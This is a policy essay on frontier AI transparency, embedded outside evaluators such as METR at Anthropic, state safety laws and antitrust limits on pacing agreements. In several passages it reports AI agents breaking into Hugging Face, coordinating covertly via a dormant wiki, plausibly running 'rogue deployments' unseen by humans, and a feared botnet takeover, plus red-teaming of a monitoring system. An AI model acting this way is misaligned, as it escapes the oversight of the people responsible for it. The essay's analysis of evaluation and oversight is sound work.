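Sacks also objects to the legislation Amodei outlined on November 30, which besides speed limits suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's reply that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies that build small custom models cannot. He calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly argued in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for certification, while startups mostly do not.

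The arithmetic supports his argument as long as no company is exempt. If an audit and a risk assessment cost a company $10 million a year, a startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 20 percent of its revenue on them. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August according to Kahn, would spend about 0.015 percent.

Amodei had responded to the accusation of regulatory capture in a post on X that August. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help those catching up. He also favours more rigorous tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. SB 53, the California law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, exempts developers with revenue below $500 million. In the example above, that exemption would mean the startup spent nothing on compliance, and the smallest company that had to comply would spend 2 percent of its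 revenue.

The dispute is largely about where to set the threshold. Sacks objects to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs, or floating-point operations, the basic calculations developers use to measure the size of a training run. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. A cutoff based on computing power could cover a company with little revenue, which an exemption based on revenue would spare. If Sacks has described the proposal correctly, he has a good case for a higher cutoff or for using both tests together. Exemptions also carry a risk, because anyone who downloads a small model can remove its safeguards.

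None of this gives the largest developers a reason to decide in private, because they can afford to comply. Sacks himself, in criticizing Amodei, says AI is "too powerful to centralize", which is hard to reconcile with letting a few large companies make their decisions unobserved. The objection also applies far more to audits and resident evaluators than to publishing a memo the company has already written.

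### Keeping the careful developer ahead

Anthropic was founded on a version of the argument that Altman made to Musk in 2015. Lawfare quotes the company describing its work as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. On this view, a lead improves safety because the developer that holds it can exercise some caution, set an example and influence the rules governments write. Anything that makes a careful developer lose its lead, including disclosure, therefore makes the outcome worse for everybody.

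In his November essay, Amodei describes how the example is supposed to spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few of these messages. He admits that a leader has more influence over other companies, and also that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the method still works to some extent from behind, which implies that a careful company would lose some, but not all, of its influence if it lost its lead.

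thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into the race to superintelligence at the same time as it draws them towards better practices. He considers even its own practices badly inadequate, so to him the exchange is a poor one. The history of the field gives the objection some weight. Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 saying that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build it himself. Amodei left OpenAI because he thought it took the dangers too lightly. Each of them had a reason to think that his own company should be in front, and there are now more companies near the front.

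Today's leads are also too short for the six months of safety work that Bostrom's developer needed. The leading US companies already keep most of their methods secret, yet none is close to six months ahead of the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the industry's leaders were coming to the same view, that no single developer could risk slowing down alone. A short lead can still give a company an extra two weeks for testing, but the longer safety work Bostrom had in mind would require a rule that binds its competitors as well.

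Secrecy also poses a problem for the argument, which depends on trusting a developer because it is careful. Outsiders can judge that care only from what the developer decides and why. A company can reasonably ask for trust while keeping its training methods private, but if it also keeps its decisions private, it is asking people to accept the argument's most important premise without evidence.

### One item at a time

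Companies tend to defend secrecy with a general appeal to competition, saying that the information is proprietary or that publishing it would weaken their market position. Bommasani and colleagues respond in the Transparency Index that such claims do not cancel the risks that the same companies acknowledge, or the value of knowing more about them. They also divide transparency into 100 yes-or-no items, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model, so that the appeal can be judged item by item. Of the ten developers they examined in 2023, at least one met the standard on 82 items and several did on 71, though none met more than 54 in all. A company that calls one of those 82 items too sensitive to publish has to explain how a competitor can disclose it.

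That is a good reply to a blanket refusal, but it doesn't settle every item, because the developers in the Index have different businesses. One that gives its weights away loses nothing by stating the model's size, while one that sells access might. No company came close to meeting all 82, so nobody has shown that a developer could publish the whole set and keep its position. Bommasani and colleagues also found that most developers did not explain how or why they had made certain release decisions, which is the matter in dispute here.

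The same approach works for a memo that a safety team writes for its board before a release. The memo contains several kinds of information, some more sensitive than others.

| Item in the memo | Who could use it, and how | When the harm fades |
|---|---|---|
| The training method behind a new skill | Rivals could copy it | When they have found it themselves |
| A way round the safeguards that still works | Attackers could use it at once | When the company has repaired it |
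| The start date of the next training run | Rivals could time their own plans to it | When the next model appears |
| Why the board accepted the remaining risk | Rivals gain little, unless it describes unreleased models | Usually by release day |
| Which employee objected, and in what words | Critics and opposing lawyers could quote it | Perhaps not for years |

The competitive argument supports delaying publication of most of these items, each for a different length of time. The exception is the employee's name, which a company could have good reason to withhold for as long as that person works in the industry, even if it publishes the objection on release day.

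## The case for letting chosen outsiders inspect instead

If a developer delays publishing most of that board memo, nobody outside the company can check the decision while there is still time to change it. Supporters of restricted disclosure want the developer to give the whole memo immediately to a few outsiders who promise to keep it confidential. These outsiders would then tell the public whether the evidence supported the decision, without telling rivals how the company trained the model or when it will train the next one.

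### Amodei's September essay

Amodei committed Anthropic to a version of this on September 12, 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. They can learn a great deal from current models, so he now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

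His plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step by itself. The other two depend on that step, because a rival has little reason to rely on a promise to slow down that it cannot verify.

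Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei also conceded in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as proof that a long report can still be incomplete. This can happen without anyone lying, because someone employed by the company decides what to leave out. Ball's example is that OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki to coordinate, which the public learned about from independent researchers. Longer reports would not solve this problem, because only someone who has seen the omitted material can say whether it matters.

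### How an embedded evaluator works

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, is the most detailed example so far, and in it the company chose its own evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts see this as a threat to independence, since a company could choose a lenient evaluator. Anthropic had proposed a remedy in June. According to The Decoder, its draft rules would have had someone rate the evaluators and assign them to companies, but in October Anthropic was still choosing its own.

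METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. However, it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses, and they could presumably make its research slower or more expensive by ending this free use.

The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic has also named as an evaluator, has closer ties to the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include economic and operational independence,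 according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but as Anthropic's business partner it still has a stake in how safe Claude looks.

METR has personal ties to the industry too. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* notes that its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of its funders are connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and David Sacks has criticised its links to people and investors around Anthropic. Such ties are hard to avoid, because people who can tell when a model is faking good behaviour often learned how at one of these companies. METR's record of publicly criticising Anthropic is some reassurance that it isn't lenient, but less so to anyone who suspects it of being too alarmed, since a shared outlook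 can also bias people towards alarm.

The six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. The evaluators don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its designs because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share the designs when the stakes justify it.

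The exemption for legal advice may matter more for strategic decisions. A company that discussed a difficult release mainly through its lawyers could keep much of its reasoning from the evaluators. Having the same access as a risk assessor also doesn't mean attending board meetings, where directors approve funding and the largest training runs. thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has already weakened somewhat at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He attributes this less to bad faith than to the expense and annoyance of protecting intellectual property from people who work in the building.

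Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six see. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation (METR, 2026). These precautions protect the developer but keep discussion narrow, as Cotra described. They are also necessary, because an evaluator with secrets from several companies is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

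The evaluators can publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can remove passages in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

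Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also defined an intermediate level, where evaluators see more than SecureBio does and can publish without approval, but don't have METR's inside access.

The evaluators can object to a decision, but they cannot stop a training run or delay a release, and Anthropic has not promised to follow their advice.

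### What inspection has turned up

METR had examined developers' private evidence for some time before it moved into Anthropic's offices. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. An employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its agents, and found new weaknesses. Outsiders could not have done either piece of work with only a public model and a system card.

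METR has also openly disagreed with Anthropic. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about model use. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people calibrate their answers to such surveys.

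The best test of restricted disclosure so far came on November 5, when METR reported on the pace of Anthropic's research after studying internal data and interviewing staff for about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

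METR had also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anyone who relied on that version would have underestimated how quickly the risks were growing, as well-informed outsiders already had. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who now works at METR, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Confidential access evidently changed METR's view, and METR could then tell everyone else.

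But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and worsen the risk that worried METR.

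Redacting the passages is reasonable if they describe research methods, and Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for secrecy. Readers cannot tell whether the passages do, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement as long as METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. A second evaluator with the same access and no contact with METR would help further, because two teams that reached the same estimate separately would be less likely to share a mistake.

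The report also showed that an evaluator's power is limited. Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, and thezvi quotes Cotra's view that the company seemed to have already crossed it. METR staff could say so, but they could not make Anthropic act. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

### The comparison with bank examiners

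Amodei and Anthropic cite banking as the precedent. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to catch dangerous bets before depositors or taxpayers pay for the losses. The examiners' findings are mostly secret, partly because publishing them could start a run on the bank. This shows that an industry can operate under permanent inspection without giving its secrets to competitors.

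Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, and most of the differences put bank examiners in a stronger position. In the United States they work for a public agency, the bank cannot choose them, and the law gives them access to all of its affairs. If a bank ignores them, the agency can fine it, restrict its business or order it to stop. There are also many more of them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading and would still miss things that matter. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and judge Anthropic by whether the team grows as the models become more capable.

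Even inspectors with real powers can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Because the findings were confidential, depositors didn't know about them and the public couldn't put pressure on the bank or its supervisors. This is a good argument for giving evaluators a right to publish, which METR has and bank examiners generally don't.

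### Who must be told what

Embedded evaluators are voluntary, and so is the broadest agreement on outside checks, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

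Under the accord, problems must be reported to senior people inside the company but need not be disclosed outside it. The auditor does not have to publish anything or warn the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a common way of testing, so one company's clean report may mean less than another's. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but he did not say what it would do. Two weeks earlier, Karpf (2026) had questioned self-policing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that the company proposing to pace the industry was also ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares.

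State laws go further, at least as written. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the main duties in California and New York, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | What a large developer tells the public | What it tells someone else | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing | The state of its controls, to a committee of its own board | September 2026, voluntarily |
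| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Critical incidents, to the state within 15 days; summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, to the state, normally every three months | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Its safety framework and system cards | Critical incidents, to the state within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as in California and New York | Much the same, plus evidence for a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

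California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At the revenue rate that Kahn gave for August, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine may still hurt a developer through bad publicity, but no large developer would change its plans to save the money.

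SB 53 comes closest to requiring disclosure of strategic decisions in its rule on safety frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law also partly covers internal deployment, because the state receives summaries of the risks. It exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the law provides for restricted disclosure.

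None of the four rules requires a developer to explain its other strategic decisions, such as starting or delaying a training run, shelving a finished model, taking new funding or lobbying against a bill. A developer has to describe the risks of a model it releases, but it doesn't have to say who objected or why the board went ahead. Europe leaves a similar gap. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models and tests before a launch, so an incident like the one at OpenAI might not be covered.

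Developers also have a lot of freedom in how they comply. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety framework, in effect one for the law and another "for real". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the legal version contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposed stricter rules that would require every frontier developer to publish regular risk reports and pay at least one qualified independent evaluator to review them publicly. That would make something like METR's reviews compulsory. According to The Decoder, the proposal also included the authority to block risky models.

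### Two proposals on one day

Amodei returned to the subject of legislation in his second essay, published on November 30. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and outlined a law based on five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account of these principles.

The first principle would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The third would require every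 frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators.

The last two principles concern speed. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, though it could use the model for safety work during that time. An agency could extend the wait. It would also set capability thresholds that no developer could cross without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei suggests no figures for them. He wants the federal law to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for the harm they cause. He also describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken, such as moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, but presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

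These principles would cover when to train, when to use a model internally and how fast to go, which are three of the decisions that current law largely leaves unregulated. The evaluators would still only report, but to a public agency that could act on their findings. thezvi agrees with the direction but does not see how to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company could not game. He also notes that the large developers already test their models, so a duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences. Others want a stronger law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control.

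A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They start from a different worry, that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it became vastly more intelligent than people. They therefore propose a limit on how far ahead of people AI can get, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

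Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose the model reads a text of N tokens (words or parts of words) and gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each step:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is an attractive common yardstick because it improves fairly smoothly as models become more capable, and a developer can calculate it without revealing how it trained the model.

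Perplexity is less useful for comparing companies, because the score depends on the chosen text and on how a model splits words into tokens. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between developers. He also said that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

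The larger difference between the two plans is who decides. Amodei would leave the decision to the law and a public agency. Altman and Brockman want developers to share standards. They say that society must settle how intelligent AI should become, but they give the government no specific role. They also do not say where the first threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei's plan is therefore better at constraining a developer that doesn't want to cooperate. Altman and Brockman's plan could start sooner because companies would not have to wait for Congress, but it would work only if rivals could believe one another.

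### Rivals as an audience

OpenAI complains in its essay that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and gives its own pause in training in September as an example. A developer might be much more willing to wait if it knew that its rivals were waiting too. Rivals are therefore an audience for information about strategic decisions, and the obvious way to inform them would be a private conversation.

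A conversation in which competing developers agree to slow down could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pact to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Whatever their motives, three developers who each agreed to delay their next model by two months would be acting much like a cartel, because their customers would wait two months longer for a better product and none of the three would lose business to the others.

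Good motives may not be much of a defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition led to cheap and dangerous work. Existing protections for joint research help only in part, according to Holland & Knight. Exchanging test methods or incident reports is probably fairly safe, but exchanging the dates of training runs is much riskier, because rivals could use them to avoid competing.

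*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that Amodei used his September essay to ask for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on pace, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. On September 18, less than a week later, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The subscribers regard those public endorsements as an unlawful agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

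Public statements alone are fairly weak evidence of a conspiracy, because US courts usually require more than proof that competitors said or did similar things. Records of private talks about when to train would be much stronger evidence, so developers have a legal reason to discuss pace in public, through the government or not at all. The accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, does not remove the legal risk. Customers could sue even if a president told prosecutors to leave the companies alone.

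Opinion is divided on whether Congress should create an antitrust exemption. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let the largest developers agree on rules that also keep newcomers out. Huijts raises the same danger under European competition law, though he thinks carefully structured talks on safety standards may be lawful there if they do not obstruct new entrants. Guidance carries less risk of abuse but protects companies less, because private plaintiffs can still sue over conduct that regulators have said they will tolerate.

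Embedded evaluators could partly solve this problem. If each developer announced its own limits and let evaluators confirm publicly that it was keeping to them, rivals could learn what they needed without talking to one another. But an evaluator who carried one company's unpublished plans to another could become the channel for an illegal agreement, which is another reason for METR to keep its teams apart. A law that set the same pace for everyone would be safer still, because companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another, and American courts have long protected competitors who lobby for a law together.

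## Has disclosure changed what developers do?

Supporters of openness expect executives to decide more carefully when critics can read their reasons. Developers rarely publish those reasons, so nobody can test the idea directly. The closest evidence comes from the documents companies do publish and from a few decisions that became public against their wishes.

### How the Transparency Index works

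Academics at Stanford and other US universities have scored developers since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses, and they include all frontier models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which again awards a point for each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company released it; and 36 cover what happens afterwards, from usage figures to whistleblower protection.

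The team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public documents and had an AI agent look for anything they had missed. Two researchers, working separately, then scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

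Each company could dispute its draft scores. The average rose by almost 10 points during this stage, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A score therefore partly reflects how much work a company put into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25, although some of the others probably had less to report anyway. Anthropic did not submit a report but still scored higher than Google, OpenAI and Meta, which did.

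### Three years of scores

The 2025 edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it in October 2026. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
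| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |

The first two editions of the Index used the same 100 indicators, but in 2024 the team began asking companies for reports, in which they could disclose information they hadn't published before. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Companies evidently answer some questions when the questions are precise and their scores are published. This is the best evidence that the Index has changed anything, though the change was in what companies published.

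The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 overstates the decline in companies' transparency. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the team made several of the others stricter. It also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged less than 22 points. The nine companies in both editions fell by about six points on average, from 55 to 49. That average combines large gains at IBM and the enterprise developer Writer with large losses at Meta and Mistral.

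Still, some of the decline was real and cannot be explained by stricter marking. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and in 2025 it named no provider. Meta once disclosed training a model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours, without the number of chips. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out.

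Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 74 percent of the companies they contacted in 2024 submitted reports, compared with 30 percent in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Any pressure that a public score put on developers in 2024 had weakened a year later.

### What a high score does not mean

The Index gives a company a point for publishing its risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which it would add safeguards or refuse to release a model. Seven of the 13 companies earned it. Lenient and strict thresholds earn the same point, and a company keeps the point even if it ignores its thresholds. The Index also covers whether anyone reviews a model before release, but not whether a review has ever changed the company's decision.

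The Index was designed to measure disclosure, so a developer could publish everything on the list and still make reckless decisions, or make careful decisions and still score 14. The rise in scores in 2024 and the fall in 2025 therefore don't show whether decisions got better or worse.

Scores also depend on the choice of indicators. *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, scored seven models on 21 measures of its own. It gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a score of 62.5 and OpenAI's o1-preview 44.7. The 2024 Index had put OpenAI two points ahead of Google, though for different models. A gap of a few points between two companies is probably not worth interpreting.

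The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on safety, which is closer to grading what they do. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+ in the institute's July 2026 index. The evaluators also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. All four knew that the institute would grade them publicly. The grades did not prevent the weakening, though the companies might have gone further without them.

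### Late and missing system cards

System cards offer a more direct test, because several developers had promised to publish this kind of information. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others signed commitments that included public transparency about how they assess and manage serious risks. Three releases in 2025 tested whether developers would keep those promises.

| Model | Public release | What the developer published | Who objected |
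|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25 | A six-page card about three weeks later and a fuller document in late April | AI governance researchers; then 60 British parliamentarians, in August |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14 | No system card; some safety test results on a web page in May | Safety researchers |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9 | A model card on August 20 | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic |

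Google and OpenAI both defended themselves by how they classified their models. Google described the early Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental release, although anyone could use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need its own system card. OpenAI had an arguable point, because its o3 model, released two days later with a system card, was more capable. But because the commitments were voluntary, each company could decide when its own applied.

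Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticized xAI, in unusually blunt terms, for releasing Grok 4 without documenting its safety tests. Both worked for competitors, but competitors are also well placed to know what testing a developer can reasonably do. xAI published a model card six weeks after the release. It is hard to say whether the criticism led to the card, because xAI may already have been planning one.

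Stanford HAI mentions that Google's delay prompted scrutiny from British lawmakers, but their letter came about four months after the fuller document appeared, so it cannot have caused the publication. At most, the letter made any similar delay in the future more embarrassing.

None of the three developers withdrew its model while the documents were missing. Where criticism had any effect, it was to get the missing documents published. A late card has some value because outsiders can find faults in it, but one published six weeks after a release gives them no chance to question the release beforehand.

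### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest reversal came in May 2024, when OpenAI stopped making departing employees choose between keeping their vested equity (shares they had already earned) and remaining free to criticise the company. Some stood to lose millions of dollars. Kokotajlo, who later argued against secret AGI projects, was among those who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI.

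Vox exposed the terms, and within about a week OpenAI had dropped them. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* reports that the company told former employees it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would, and that it removed the language from its exit paperwork. It also released people from nondisparagement agreements they had already signed, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision.

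OpenAI had little to lose by making this change. If it had never taken back anyone's equity, it gave up a threat but no money. Keeping the terms would have made it harder to retain staff, because the people it had wronged were its own employees, whom rivals were eager to hire.

In the same month, OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up a year earlier to work on controlling far more capable AI. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The news coverage was at least as damaging as the coverage of the exit agreements, and ran at the same time, but OpenAI did not bring the team back. Doing so would have meant giving researchers and computing power to safety work instead of products, which costs a company far more than rewriting a contract.

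### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal law on AI safety that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. Wiblin explains that critics were worried by the limits it placed on federal and state governments. To stop a training run, the Commerce Secretary would have had to persuade a single federal court in Washington that a catastrophe was imminent and that no milder measure would work. Any order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or obtain independent evaluations.

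Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. The policy researcher Charlie Bullock was less critical and gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a reasonable bill when other developers had proposed none. He also pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might still hesitate to give sweeping shutdown powers to a president with a grudge against one AI company.

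Anthropic reacted quickly, and by October 20 Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the text. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promising new language that would keep an important role for states in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

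Wiblin replied that this would still leave states unable to halt a training run themselves. Amodei went further in his November 30 essay, writing that a federal law should let states pass stricter laws. Anthropic's public position on this important question thus changed within six weeks of outsiders seeing a document it had meant for a few lawmakers. However, the leak may not have been Amodei's only reason, and an essay is easier to change than a bill.

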